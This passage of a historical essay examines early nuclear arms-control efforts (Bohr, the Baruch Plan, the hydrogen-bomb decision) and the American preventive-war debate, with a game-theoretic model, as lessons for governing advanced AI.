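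Truman never saw the petition. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, insisted that it go through official channels. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), Groves did not send it to the secretary of war until August, when an assistant filed it as secret. Gene Dannen, who published an annotated text of the petition, found lists in the same archive file that sorted the petition's signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and recorded when many of them had left the project. He concludes that officials probably drew up the lists to retaliate.

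The scientists disagreed among themselves about using the bomb, so the government did not simply overrule them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bomb, advised in June 1945 with Fermi and two others that there was no acceptable alternative to using it. He also talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition at Los Alamos. But Szilard's experience should worry anyone who hopes to alarm a leader into caution. He had wanted the bomb only because Germany might get it first. Roosevelt's officials accepted that warning, but they kept the bomb after the German threat had ended.

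### Bohr's case for telling Stalin

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned of the Anglo-American bomb project when he reached England. He expected the wartime alliance with the Soviet Union to break down after the war and an arms race to follow. He spent the next year and a half trying to persuade the British and American governments to approach Moscow before that happened. His *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950) includes long extracts from his memoranda.

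Niels Bohr argued that the United States would not keep its lead. The bomb project had proved much smaller than anyone expected, and scientists kept finding easier ways to produce the material, so any large industrial country would eventually be able to make a bomb. In July 1944 he warned Roosevelt that without some agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He thought that to prevent a secret competition, states would have to open their industry and military preparations to one another, which none would do without a guarantee of common security.

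Bohr thought the side in the lead should raise this before the bomb existed. The first conversation could reveal very little, since it would be enough to ask what each government would do if the possibilities physicists already discussed proved real. He argued that the partners could judge one another's sincerity only by discussing what concessions each was prepared to make. In March 1945 he added that if the Americans waited until others had begun to compete, the same offer would look like "an attempt at coercion".

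In trust-dilemma terms, Bohr was proposing a low-risk way to learn whether the rival would hold back. Oppenheimer recalled in The New York Review of Books in 1964 that Bohr knew openness would be out of character for the Soviet government. Bohr hoped that an early, friendly approach, with an offer of scientific and industrial cooperation, might change that character.

Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice, described Bohr's ideas to Roosevelt early in 1944, and Roosevelt sent back an encouraging message for Bohr to take to London. Churchill saw Bohr there on 16 May. According to Oppenheimer, Churchill bickered with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr could hardly speak. *The Thinkability of Nuclear Weapons*, a newsletter essay by johnw, quotes Bohr's son Aage complaining that Churchill lectured them "like schoolboys". Churchill told Bohr not to worry, because the new bomb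 was only a bigger one and did not change the principles of war (Kimball, *The Bomb and the Special Relationship*, 2007). Bohr then wrote to Churchill (*Bohr Letter to Churchill*, 1944), but Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

Roosevelt was kinder. He met Bohr on 26 August for an hour and a half, by Aage's account, and Bohr came away greatly encouraged. But Bohr may have read too much into the meeting. Kimball repeats Eleanor Roosevelt's warning that visitors often mistakenly thought her husband had agreed with them.

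About three weeks later Roosevelt and Churchill met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled an aide-mémoire, a short record of what they had agreed. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) gives its text; "tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project. The two leaders rejected the suggestion that they tell the world about the project in order to seek international control, and agreed to keep it in the utmost secrecy. They thought they might perhaps use a bomb against Japan "after mature consideration". American and British collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Officials were to make enquiries about Professor Bohr and ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

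Bohr wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, and to explain matters publicly only if they reached an understanding. He had not suggested informing the world. The misreading went further in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), a record of a White House meeting on 22 September. Bush wrote there that he believed Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and have Britain and America keep the peace together, which is close to the opposite of Bohr's plan.

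The two leaders had themselves agreed to divide control of the bomb between their two countries. They promised in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 not to use the bomb, or pass information about it to anyone else, without each other's consent. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire extended the partnership into peacetime and left out the Soviet Union, which was then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Bush recorded that Roosevelt wanted complete interchange with Britain after the war, apparently on the understanding that they would use the bomb "jointly or not at all".

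The arrangement depended on Roosevelt and Churchill personally. When Roosevelt died in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of the aide-mémoire, and Churchill had to send a photograph of it with a covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, after it had ended atomic cooperation with Britain through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

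Roosevelt and Churchill may not count as convinced leaders. Kimball thinks both at times saw the bomb as just a "bigger bang", and cites Conant's opinion that it never held Roosevelt's attention for long. In *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush was appalled that the president seemed to have thought the matter "only part way through". But they cannot have considered it an ordinary weapon, or they would have had less reason to hide it so carefully from an ally. Cherwell also told the Americans that Britain valued it mainly as a way to restrain the Soviet Union after the war. Roosevelt and Churchill seem to have believed in the bomb enough to want a monopoly but not enough to think hard about what would happen when it ended, so a safety advocate could fairly say that they needed more persuading.

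The secrecy was also less useful than it looked, because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, as Roosevelt knew by September 1943. Kimball suggests that Roosevelt still said nothing to Stalin partly because telling him and then refusing to share the details might have caused an open quarrel, which silence postponed.

### Stalin and Hiroshima

Stalin had known of Allied work on the bomb for years. His spies learned of the British project in September 1941. A year later the Soviet State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) ordered scientists to resume research and to report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who was spying for Moscow, warned that the Americans planned a test for July and would use the bomb on Japan if it worked.

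None of this convinced Stalin that the bomb was important. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising the historian David Holloway's research, reports that Stalin, his security chief Lavrenty Beria and his foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov did not understand the role the bomb would soon play in international relations. Kimball adds that Stalin's scientists had told him a weapon would take ten to twenty years to develop.

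A committee of advisers had recommended that Truman use the Potsdam conference in July 1945 to begin talks with the allies about the future of atomic energy. Instead he left his interpreter behind, walked over to Stalin and remarked that the United States had a powerful new weapon. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck with it. Oppenheimer wrote that this "was carrying casualness rather far."

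Hiroshima did what Fuchs's reports had not. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945), with Stalin in the chair, put Beria at the head of a Special Committee over all work on uranium. Its powers were extraordinary:

- It had ten days to recommend which laboratories, design bureaus and factories should move to a new directorate under its control.
- It had its own account at the State Bank and set the directorate's funding, workforce and supplies, which the state planners then had to provide.
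- No other organisation could interfere in the directorate's affairs, or even ask about its work, without special permission.
- Beria was to supervise all foreign intelligence on the bomb.

Two of its nine members were leading physicists. Igor Kurchatov directed the scientific work, and Pyotr Kapitsa had written the letter inviting Bohr to Russia that reached Bohr in London in 1944. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." In January 1946 Stalin also told him not to look for a specially Russian way to the bomb. The Wilson Center quotes Stalin comparing the bomb to the steam locomotive, which had also been crude at first. Soviet designers planned to copy both American types, the plutonium bomb and the uranium bomb.

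The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Groves had forecast that it might need as long as twenty years, but it took four. Stalin's own scientists had given much the same estimate before Hiroshima, and perhaps a normal effort would have taken that long. Such forecasts are unreliable because they assume the rival's interest will stay the same, and a successful demonstration changes it. Stolen designs also helped, as did the end of the war, which freed money and people the army had needed. Hiroshima was not the only reason for the speed, but it explains why Stalin spent so much of a ruined country's resources on the bomb.

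Fear of the bomb itself seems to have played little part in Stalin's thinking, and the Wilson Center article warns against attributing his interest in it to terror at its power. Holloway's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima* says the Soviet leaders believed the attack was directed against them, and the Carnegie Corporation of New York describes Stalin's concern that the Americans could now shape the postwar settlement. He thus believed strongly in the advantage the bomb gave and worried little about the technology, the combination most likely to produce racing.

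### Why international control failed

American officials who took the bomb very seriously disagreed on what to do about it. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves wrote that if the United States kept its lead, the chances of preserving world peace would greatly increase (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, 1945). Two days later Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned Truman that the country almost certainly could not stay alone in its position indefinitely (*Memorandum discussed with the President*, 1945).

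At Potsdam, Stimson advised Truman to go slowly on any disclosure until the Soviet government honoured the freedoms in its own constitution, and to consider how the American head start might help to bring that about. By 11 September, when he wrote the *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), he still wanted a freer Russia but no longer thought the United States could use the bomb to get one. He advised Truman to consult Britain and then approach Moscow directly with a proposal to limit the use of the bomb in war and develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes. His deputy, Robert Patterson, supported him in the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, noting that the approach might lead to a proposal to stop work on the bomb.

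Stimson is the best example in this period of the kind of official safety advocates hope for, one whose belief in a weapon's power led him towards restraint. But he was an adviser about to retire, and Truman preferred a different plan. Bush wanted similar controls but thought the United Nations should negotiate them, which Stimson had specifically warned against. According to the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, the UN route appealed to Truman, and particularly to Byrnes, because it avoided any immediate need to deal with the Soviets on matters of substance. When Byrnes asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime, Groves and Bush suggested a voluntary step that would make the material unavailable for weapons without a period of preparation, but the government went on expanding its arsenal.

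Dean Acheson, the under-secretary of state, led a committee to work out the controls, and David Lilienthal chaired its panel of experts, which included Oppenheimer. The main difficulty was that the same uranium and much of the same machinery could serve either a power station or a bomb, so inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough. In March 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report therefore recommended that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants, leaving only the safe activities to states. If a state seized a plant, everyone would know at once and have time to respond before it could make a bomb.

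Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the idea to the United Nations. Baruch opened his speech on 14 June 1946 with the words "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made the plan harsher by adding automatic punishment for violations, which went well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended (Carnegie Endowment 2005). He also wanted to remove the great powers' Security Council veto on atomic matters. The United States would destroy its own stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a June 2026 LessWrong post that applies the episode to superintelligence, calls this commitment "a pinky promise".

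In reply, Soviet diplomats proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union would then join a system of control under the Security Council, where it had a veto. Nuremberg Media's *Baruch Plan on Nuclear Arms Control Presented to UN* (2021), a Russian account sympathetic to the Soviet position, says that Moscow would not allow inspections of its facilities while the Americans had a monopoly.

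Each side proposed an order of steps that put most of the risk on the other. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would open its industry to inspectors and give up its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its bombs while large Soviet armies remained in Europe and nobody could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Even if both governments had preferred a world without the bomb, neither trusted the other enough to go first.

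The two governments may not have preferred it. On 21 June 1946, a week after Baruch's speech, the USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) set out the work of a new bomb design bureau. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN commission voted on Baruch's plan on 31 December, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. According to the Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947.

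In the Baruch Plan, a government that believed in the bomb offered to give it up. The plan is a weak counterexample to the idea that convinced leaders never propose restraint, because the Americans would have kept their monopoly until every rival had lost the means to break it. In his postscript, Kimball blames the two wartime leaders for creating this problem and attributes their pursuit of a monopoly to hubris, since neither feared a Soviet attack right after the war.

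### Whether a better offer could have worked

Historians disagree about whether the failure of internationalisation was avoidable. Kimball thinks Roosevelt and Churchill ruled it out before anyone had tested it. Oppenheimer did not claim that success was certain, but he believed that by 1946 Washington had lost its chance to bring the Soviets in as partners from the beginning.

Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, is more pessimistic. He thinks Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if Roosevelt had followed Bohr's advice. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents with a commentary by Holloway, gives similar evidence for 1946, when Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

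The documents are good evidence against the Baruch Plan but weaker evidence against Bohr's proposal, because they date from after Hiroshima, when Stalin had already given Beria his committee. In 1944 Stalin did not yet understand what the bomb would mean. He might readily have given up a weapon he didn't value in return for help with reconstruction or a share in atomic power. Or an American president's offer of great concessions to control the bomb might have convinced him of its importance and led him to begin the crash programme a year earlier.

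Holloway is probably right that no offer would have kept Stalin from wanting a bomb, given how little he trusted his allies and how well his spies served him. But Bohr's proposal didn't depend on Stalin being trustworthy, because the Soviets already knew about the project and little would have been lost by asking. The risk was what Stalin would ask for next, and Roosevelt was not ready to answer that.

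The effort at international control failed even though it had supporters. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about newer technologies and find that even radical schemes can win broad support. Stimson, Bush, Conant and Oppenheimer all favoured international control in some form, but they could not settle whether to approach Moscow directly or through the United Nations. The president took the course that let him postpone the hardest conversation.

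In 1948 Bohr again urged the American government to pursue openness. He published his case himself in June 1950, nine months after the first Soviet test and a few months after Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb.

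## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The scientists who feared the hydrogen bomb got a better hearing than Bohr or Szilard had. They were the government's senior advisers on atomic weapons. Their written objections reached Truman before anyone knew how to build the bomb, but he overruled them within three months.

### The Soviet test and the Super

On 23 September 1949 Truman announced that the Soviet Union had set off an atomic explosion. Gordon Arneson, who advised the State Department on atomic energy, recalled in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, doubted this and thought a Soviet plant had blown up. Arneson said that a panel including Oppenheimer and Bush found the evidence unmistakable.

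Since 1942 American physicists had been studying a much larger bomb, which they called the Super. It would use an atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Deuterium is plentiful and cheap, and adding more would make a bigger explosion, so only the difficulty of delivering the bomb limited its power.

On 5 October Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to put as much talent and money into the Super as the first atomic bombs had taken. In a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books, McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, reconstructed what followed. The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez soon took up the cause, as did Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. By mid-October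 they were lobbying the Pentagon.

### The advisers' report

Strauss asked the commission to refer his proposal to its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists and engineers under Oppenheimer whose technical advice the commissioners almost always followed. Eight of its members met on 29 and 30 October, and none endorsed a high-priority programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) still supported other work on nuclear weapons. In the same report it asked for studies of how to make more uranium and plutonium for bombs, and for more work on battlefield atomic weapons. Some of the committee's doubts about the Super were technical. The Super would almost certainly need tritium, a form of hydrogen made in reactors. Calculation could not settle whether a design would work, so the government would have to build and explode one, and perhaps many. The committee was also unsure whether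 the Super would do more damage per dollar than atomic bombs. Even so, it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years.

Their moral objection was that a bomb able to devastate hundreds of square miles could not be confined to military targets, so a decision to use it would be a decision to kill a vast number of civilians. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed an annex stating that nobody should ever produce the weapon. They hoped that the United States could set an example by holding back, and so limit "the totality of war". If the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb anyway and used it, they argued, American atomic bombs would be about as effective in reprisal as a hydrogen bomb.

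In a separate annex, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed that the United States invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because existing instruments would probably detect a test. The majority proposed no such bargain and relied on the Soviet Union to follow a good example.

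The five commissioners also split in their memorandum to Truman, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the weapon at that time. Smyth added that a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to raise arms control with Moscow through secret channels, then build the bomb if the talks failed.

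### The case for building it

McMahon sent Truman the fullest argument for the Super, a letter of about 5,000 words that the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He thought the advisers had contradicted themselves by describing the Super as different in kind from an atomic bomb while doubting its military value. He argued that if it was so much more destructive, it must be militarily decisive. By his figures, one large Super could devastate as much ground as 143 atomic bombs. He wrote that an attacker could destroy the enemy's main industrial areas with half a dozen Supers and use its atomic bombs on the air and sea bases from which the enemy would have struck back.

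The advisers' claims contradicted each other less than McMahon thought. A weapon can be terrible for humanity and still add little to a large arsenal if few targets are big enough to need it. Moscow and Leningrad, the largest Soviet cities, covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and ordinary atomic bombs could destroy both. McMahon answered that Soviet industry was growing and that a Super could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target. But the advisers' moral case centered on the bomb's unlimited power, which was also the best reason to want to have it first.

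McMahon shared their horror. He agreed that arms races lead to war and that American cities had the most to lose from the Super. He suggested that Truman address the United Nations and turn public revulsion into pressure on Moscow to accept international control. He would have given the weapon up under an enforceable agreement, so his preferences were those of a trust dilemma. But he would not rely on "a mere paper pledge", and he thought it reckless to assume that Soviet scientists were not already hard at work. He wrote that catastrophe was almost certain if Russia got the Super first, but that there was a chance of survival if the United States did.

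The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) reached the same conclusion in a much shorter memorandum on 23 November. They called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not, and said American restraint would not stop others from developing it. They thought these points and the weapon's military uses decisively outweighed any moral objection. Two days later, Strauss argued in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that "a government of atheists" was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds.

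### Truman's question

Truman asked Johnson, Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, by then secretary of state, to advise him. Johnson and Lilienthal disagreed so bitterly at their first meeting that Acheson kept them apart and negotiated a recommendation with each.

Acheson was probably the person the opponents had the best chance of persuading. He had led the committee behind the 1946 plan for international control, and the prospect of the Super depressed him. In the *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* (1989), Arneson says that Acheson talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal. After an hour and a half with Oppenheimer, Acheson told Arneson that he hadn't understood the argument, and asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" Bundy finds that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave solid reasons for thinking the Soviet Union would follow an American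 example.

Acheson may not have been able to change Truman's mind. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of being "blitzed" by the military but seems to have had little doubt about his decision. By 19 January he had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' paper made good sense. Newspapers had begun to write about the bomb, and he wanted to act before a public debate forced him to.

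On 31 January 1950 the three advisers brought Truman a two-page recommendation. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Truman cut short Lilienthal's speech of regret and did not read the supporting analysis. In the best-known account he asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and he said that in that case there was no choice. This account comes second-hand from Arneson, who, in Bundy's view, probably heard it from Acheson almost immediately afterwards.

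Truman's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) made the decision sound routine. He had told the commission "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Formally he had approved only the work needed to find out whether the bomb was possible. His advisers had asked, in a paper quoted in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, whether even that would prejudge the larger decisions. In early March Truman secretly ordered an all-out effort.

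Truman's question was easy to answer, because the commissioners, including the three who opposed the bomb, had already told him that the Soviet Union could probably build it about as quickly as the United States. But it followed that the United States had to build it too only if the Soviet Union would do so whatever Washington did, and if having the bomb alone would let Moscow defeat or coerce a country with a large atomic arsenal. The committee's majority had denied the second point. In the two-state game, they thought the prize, A, was small enough for the United States to hold back even while its rival raced. The Joint Chiefs disagreed, and nobody worked out for Truman how dangerous a delay would be.

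Once the question became whether the Soviets could build the weapon, objections to the weapon itself no longer counted against building it. If anything, they strengthened the case, because the more terrible the Super was, the worse a Soviet monopoly would be. Truman could have accepted everything his scientists said about the bomb and still taken it as a reason to hurry. Bundy thinks Truman made the right choice on the evidence before him, but that narrowing the issue to the need to keep ahead of Moscow "falsified" it.

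The opponents had other disadvantages. Members of the General Advisory Committee obeyed an order to keep their recommendations secret, and Rabi later regretted that they had left the lobbying to the other side. The Communists had just won the civil war in China, and Truman had more critics on the right than on the left. Bundy argues that any president who renounced the Super would have suffered severe political damage if the Soviet Union had then appeared to get it.

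The dispute also affected which advisers later presidents would hear from. In 1954 a government board considered whether to restore Oppenheimer's security clearance, and one of the charges was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, dismissed that charge as irrelevant, but he wrote that anyone who advised on such matters must have "a genuine conviction" that the country needed the strongest possible offensive forces. Bundy remarks that President Eisenhower would not have met that requirement. Oppenheimer did not get his clearance back.

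### Whether Stalin would have held back too

Soviet work on a hydrogen bomb had begun well before Truman's decision. According to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*, the physicist Igor Tamm received orders in June 1948 to help study whether one was possible, and brought in several students, including Andrei Sakharov. The majority of the General Advisory Committee was right that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union, and the programme may have encouraged it. *Thermonuclear Milestones* (Goncharov, 1996) reports that within four days of Truman's directive, Beria's Special Committee discussed how to move the Soviet work along. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered work on two designs.

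Sakharov, who was one of the main designers of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, wrote in his memoirs, published in 1990, that Stalin and Beria already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing would have dissuaded them. He thought they would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness or stupidity, and would have pressed on either way. Sakharov was a junior physicist in 1950 and could only infer what Stalin would have thought, but the record of Soviet work supports him. This is strong evidence that the Soviet Union would not have followed an American example.

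It is less damaging to the proposal by Fermi and Rabi, which did not require Stalin to be impressed by anyone's good faith. Bundy thinks the proposal could easily have become a ban on thermonuclear tests. Each government would have watched for the other's tests with the methods that had detected the Soviet atomic explosion in 1949. No inspector would have had to enter Soviet territory, so the ban would have avoided one of the main obstacles to the Baruch Plan. Theoretical work could have continued, but the ban would have covered the most important step, because nobody could be sure of having a working bomb without a test.

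McMahon had already objected that a warning would be useless if the United States was by then so far behind that the Soviet Union got the bomb first. The later tests give some idea of how serious this danger was. The United States set off the first large thermonuclear explosion on 1 November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that got part of its energy from fusion on 12 August 1953, and a bomb comparable to the American design only on 22 November 1955. The American design depended on an idea that Teller had in 1951, and Soviet physicists arrived at it about three years later, according to Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*.

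Strauss believed that if the Americans had waited for the first Soviet test, they might never have had time to catch up. Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, disagreed. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he worked out how events might have gone if Truman had followed his advisers' advice, including a worst plausible case, and concluded that the advice had been basically correct. He thought that even if the United States had done nothing until the Soviet test of 1953, it could have produced equivalent weapons in time, with a much larger stock of atomic bombs to protect it meanwhile.

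York's case is persuasive in hindsight, but Truman could not have known how quickly Soviet scientists would work. American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years. Still, this uncertainty is a better argument against renouncing the Super outright than against proposing a test ban. If Stalin had refused a ban, Truman could have gone ahead after a short delay and with a stronger public case, much as Dean had suggested in November. Bundy's complaint is that no one put the idea to Truman, and he finds no evidence that Acheson ever studied it. He does not claim that Stalin would have accepted.

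The people who knew most about arms control had reasons to avoid the idea. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all watched the Soviet Union reject the plan of 1946, and they knew that looking soft on inspection was dangerous. Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any plan less strict than the existing American one would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. Bundy suspects that disgust with the lobbying for the Super pushed Oppenheimer, who as late as 21 October had said that exploring the bomb was unavoidable, towards complete opposition.

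A test ban could prevent the hydrogen bomb only if it came before the first test, but some leaders understood the danger only after seeing the results of tests. Churchill had dismissed Bohr's warnings in 1944, but by 1955 he was telling Parliament that the hydrogen bomb had revolutionised "the entire foundation of human affairs". Vannevar Bush saw the difficulty early in 1952 and privately urged Acheson to seek an agreement before the first American test. Acheson thought the programme had too much technical and political momentum to stop. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. When he heard a suggestion to postpone it until after the November election, he rejected it as letting politics interfere with national security.

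## Preventive war and sabotage

While Truman's advisers argued about how to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, some prominent people wanted the West to use the American lead before it disappeared. A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to be stronger later. Between 1945 and 1954 the United States had a motive for such a war and, towards the end, the means, but it never attacked. Its reasons for not attacking matter for AI, because a government that expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage would have a similar motive.

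### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so there ought to be a bargain that each would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach it. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising power cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war in this way even if neither side is mistaken about anything.

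Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 now and 3 in the future. One of them has a 0.6 chance of winning a war now, but only a 0.1 chance later. Each side loses 0.4 by fighting, and the winner gets everything from then on. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 = 2.0.

If the declining state keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it today is all of today's share, worth 1. A later war would bring the declining state 0.1 × 3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so it could not credibly threaten to fight, and the rival could keep the whole of the future. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the declining state, so it attacks.

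Both states could do better than fighting today. If the declining state got 55 per cent of everything, now and later, it would have 2.2 and its rival 1.8, and the rival can expect only 1.2 from a war today. But once the rival was stronger, it would get 1.35 by honouring the deal and 0.9 × 3 − 0.4 = 2.3 by fighting. The declining state foresees this, so it rejects the deal.

Changing any one of the numbers can restore peace:

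| What changes | Fighting now | Peace, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| The later chance of winning is 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| The future is worth 1 instead of 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| War costs each side 1.5 instead of 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

A leader who believes that a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage will see almost no chance of winning a later war. That leader will also give the future a lot of weight, because whoever wins may stay dominant permanently. Both judgments make war more attractive. The third factor, the expected losses from fighting, depends mostly on how the rival can retaliate.

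### The American debate, 1945–1954

After 1945 the United States was the declining state in the sense that its officials expected it to lose its atomic monopoly. In January 1946 General Groves wrote that if the country were truly realistic, it would destroy the atomic weapons capacity of any power it did not fully trust, before that power could become a threat.

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell was a less likely advocate of preventive war. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), he proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. He mostly wanted the West to use the threat of war to make Moscow accept international control of atomic energy, and he hoped that Moscow would give in. But in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted having thought that it might be necessary to fight if Moscow kept refusing. Russell was willing to risk a war while only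 one country had the bomb because he feared the bomb so deeply.

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory who worked on the bomb, seems to have set no such condition. After he died in 1957, *Life* magazine quoted him on bombing the Russians: "If you say today at five o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" The remark is second-hand and may have been partly a joke, but it fits what his colleagues remembered of his views.

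In 1944 Winston Churchill assured Bohr that the atomic bomb was only a bigger bomb. In April 1948, while out of office, he told the American ambassador that the West should order the Soviet Union out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to "raze their cities" if it refused. He had become more aggressive as he came to appreciate the bomb's power, and he did not give his speech about the hydrogen bomb until 1955.

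The argument for preventive war became public in the summer of 1950, during the Korean War. On 25 August Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in Boston that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, which would make them the first "aggressors for peace". The State Department disowned the speech at once. On 1 September Truman told the country that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". Within days a newspaper quoted Major General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, as saying he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him, and he retired that year. Truman sent Matthews to Ireland as ambassador in 1951.

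The government had already considered the idea in secret in NSC-68, a strategy review finished in April 1950. NSC-68 expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 atomic bombs by 1954, enough to do the United States serious harm in a surprise attack. It rejected war, one of four possible courses it listed, because an American attack would probably not make Moscow surrender, the Soviet army could still overrun most of Eurasia, and Western Europe might never recover from the long war that would follow. It added that a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive".

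President Eisenhower came closer to the idea of preventive war than Truman had. On 8 September 1953, less than a month after the first Soviet test of a bomb that used fusion, he sent his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, a memorandum about the cost of staying ahead. He feared that an endless arms race would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, Americans would have to ask whether their duty to future generations required them to "initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate". This is the commitment problem, except that he feared the expense of the race more than defeat.

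The following May, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of provoking a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real menace. General Matthew Ridgway, the army chief of staff, objected that this was contrary to every principle on which the nation stood. In August Eisenhower told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, although he had weighed the question himself a year earlier. Late in 1954 he approved a policy paper under which the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

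### Why the United States held back

The simplest explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s is that it had too few bombs. It had about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. In May 1949 a committee of officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but would not by itself bring about surrender. A shortage of bombs cannot explain Eisenhower's restraint, because the United States had more than a thousand by 1953. Few Soviet bombers could reach American cities at that time.

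Western Europe's vulnerability explains more of America's restraint than any other practical reason. Soviet troops could have occupied much of the region in the 1940s even if Soviet cities were destroyed, and by 1953 Soviet bombs could also reach London and Paris. By attacking, the United States would have started a war that its allies would probably lose.

The moral objection is harder to assess because everyone who raised it also had other reasons to oppose preventive war. Scott Silverstone, in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007), attributes much of American restraint to a common belief that unprovoked attack was wrong. Truman's government quickly disowned Matthews, which supports this view. But Marc Trachtenberg's archival study, *A Wasting Asset* (1989), shows that officials took preventive war more seriously in private than their public statements suggested. Ridgway's principles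 did not stop other officers from raising the idea again. Moral objections probably made it harder to win support for a war of choice, and they may have discouraged officials from working out whether one could succeed.

Deterrence mattered because American leaders expected the loss of their lead to bring a stand-off in which each side could destroy the other, not to leave them at Moscow's mercy. That outcome is closer to the 0.5 in the second row of the table than to the 0.1 in the first. Eisenhower also saw little value in winning. In June 1954 he asked a group of senior officers what they would do with a defeated Soviet Union, which he imagined as a vast area of starvation and disaster without a government.

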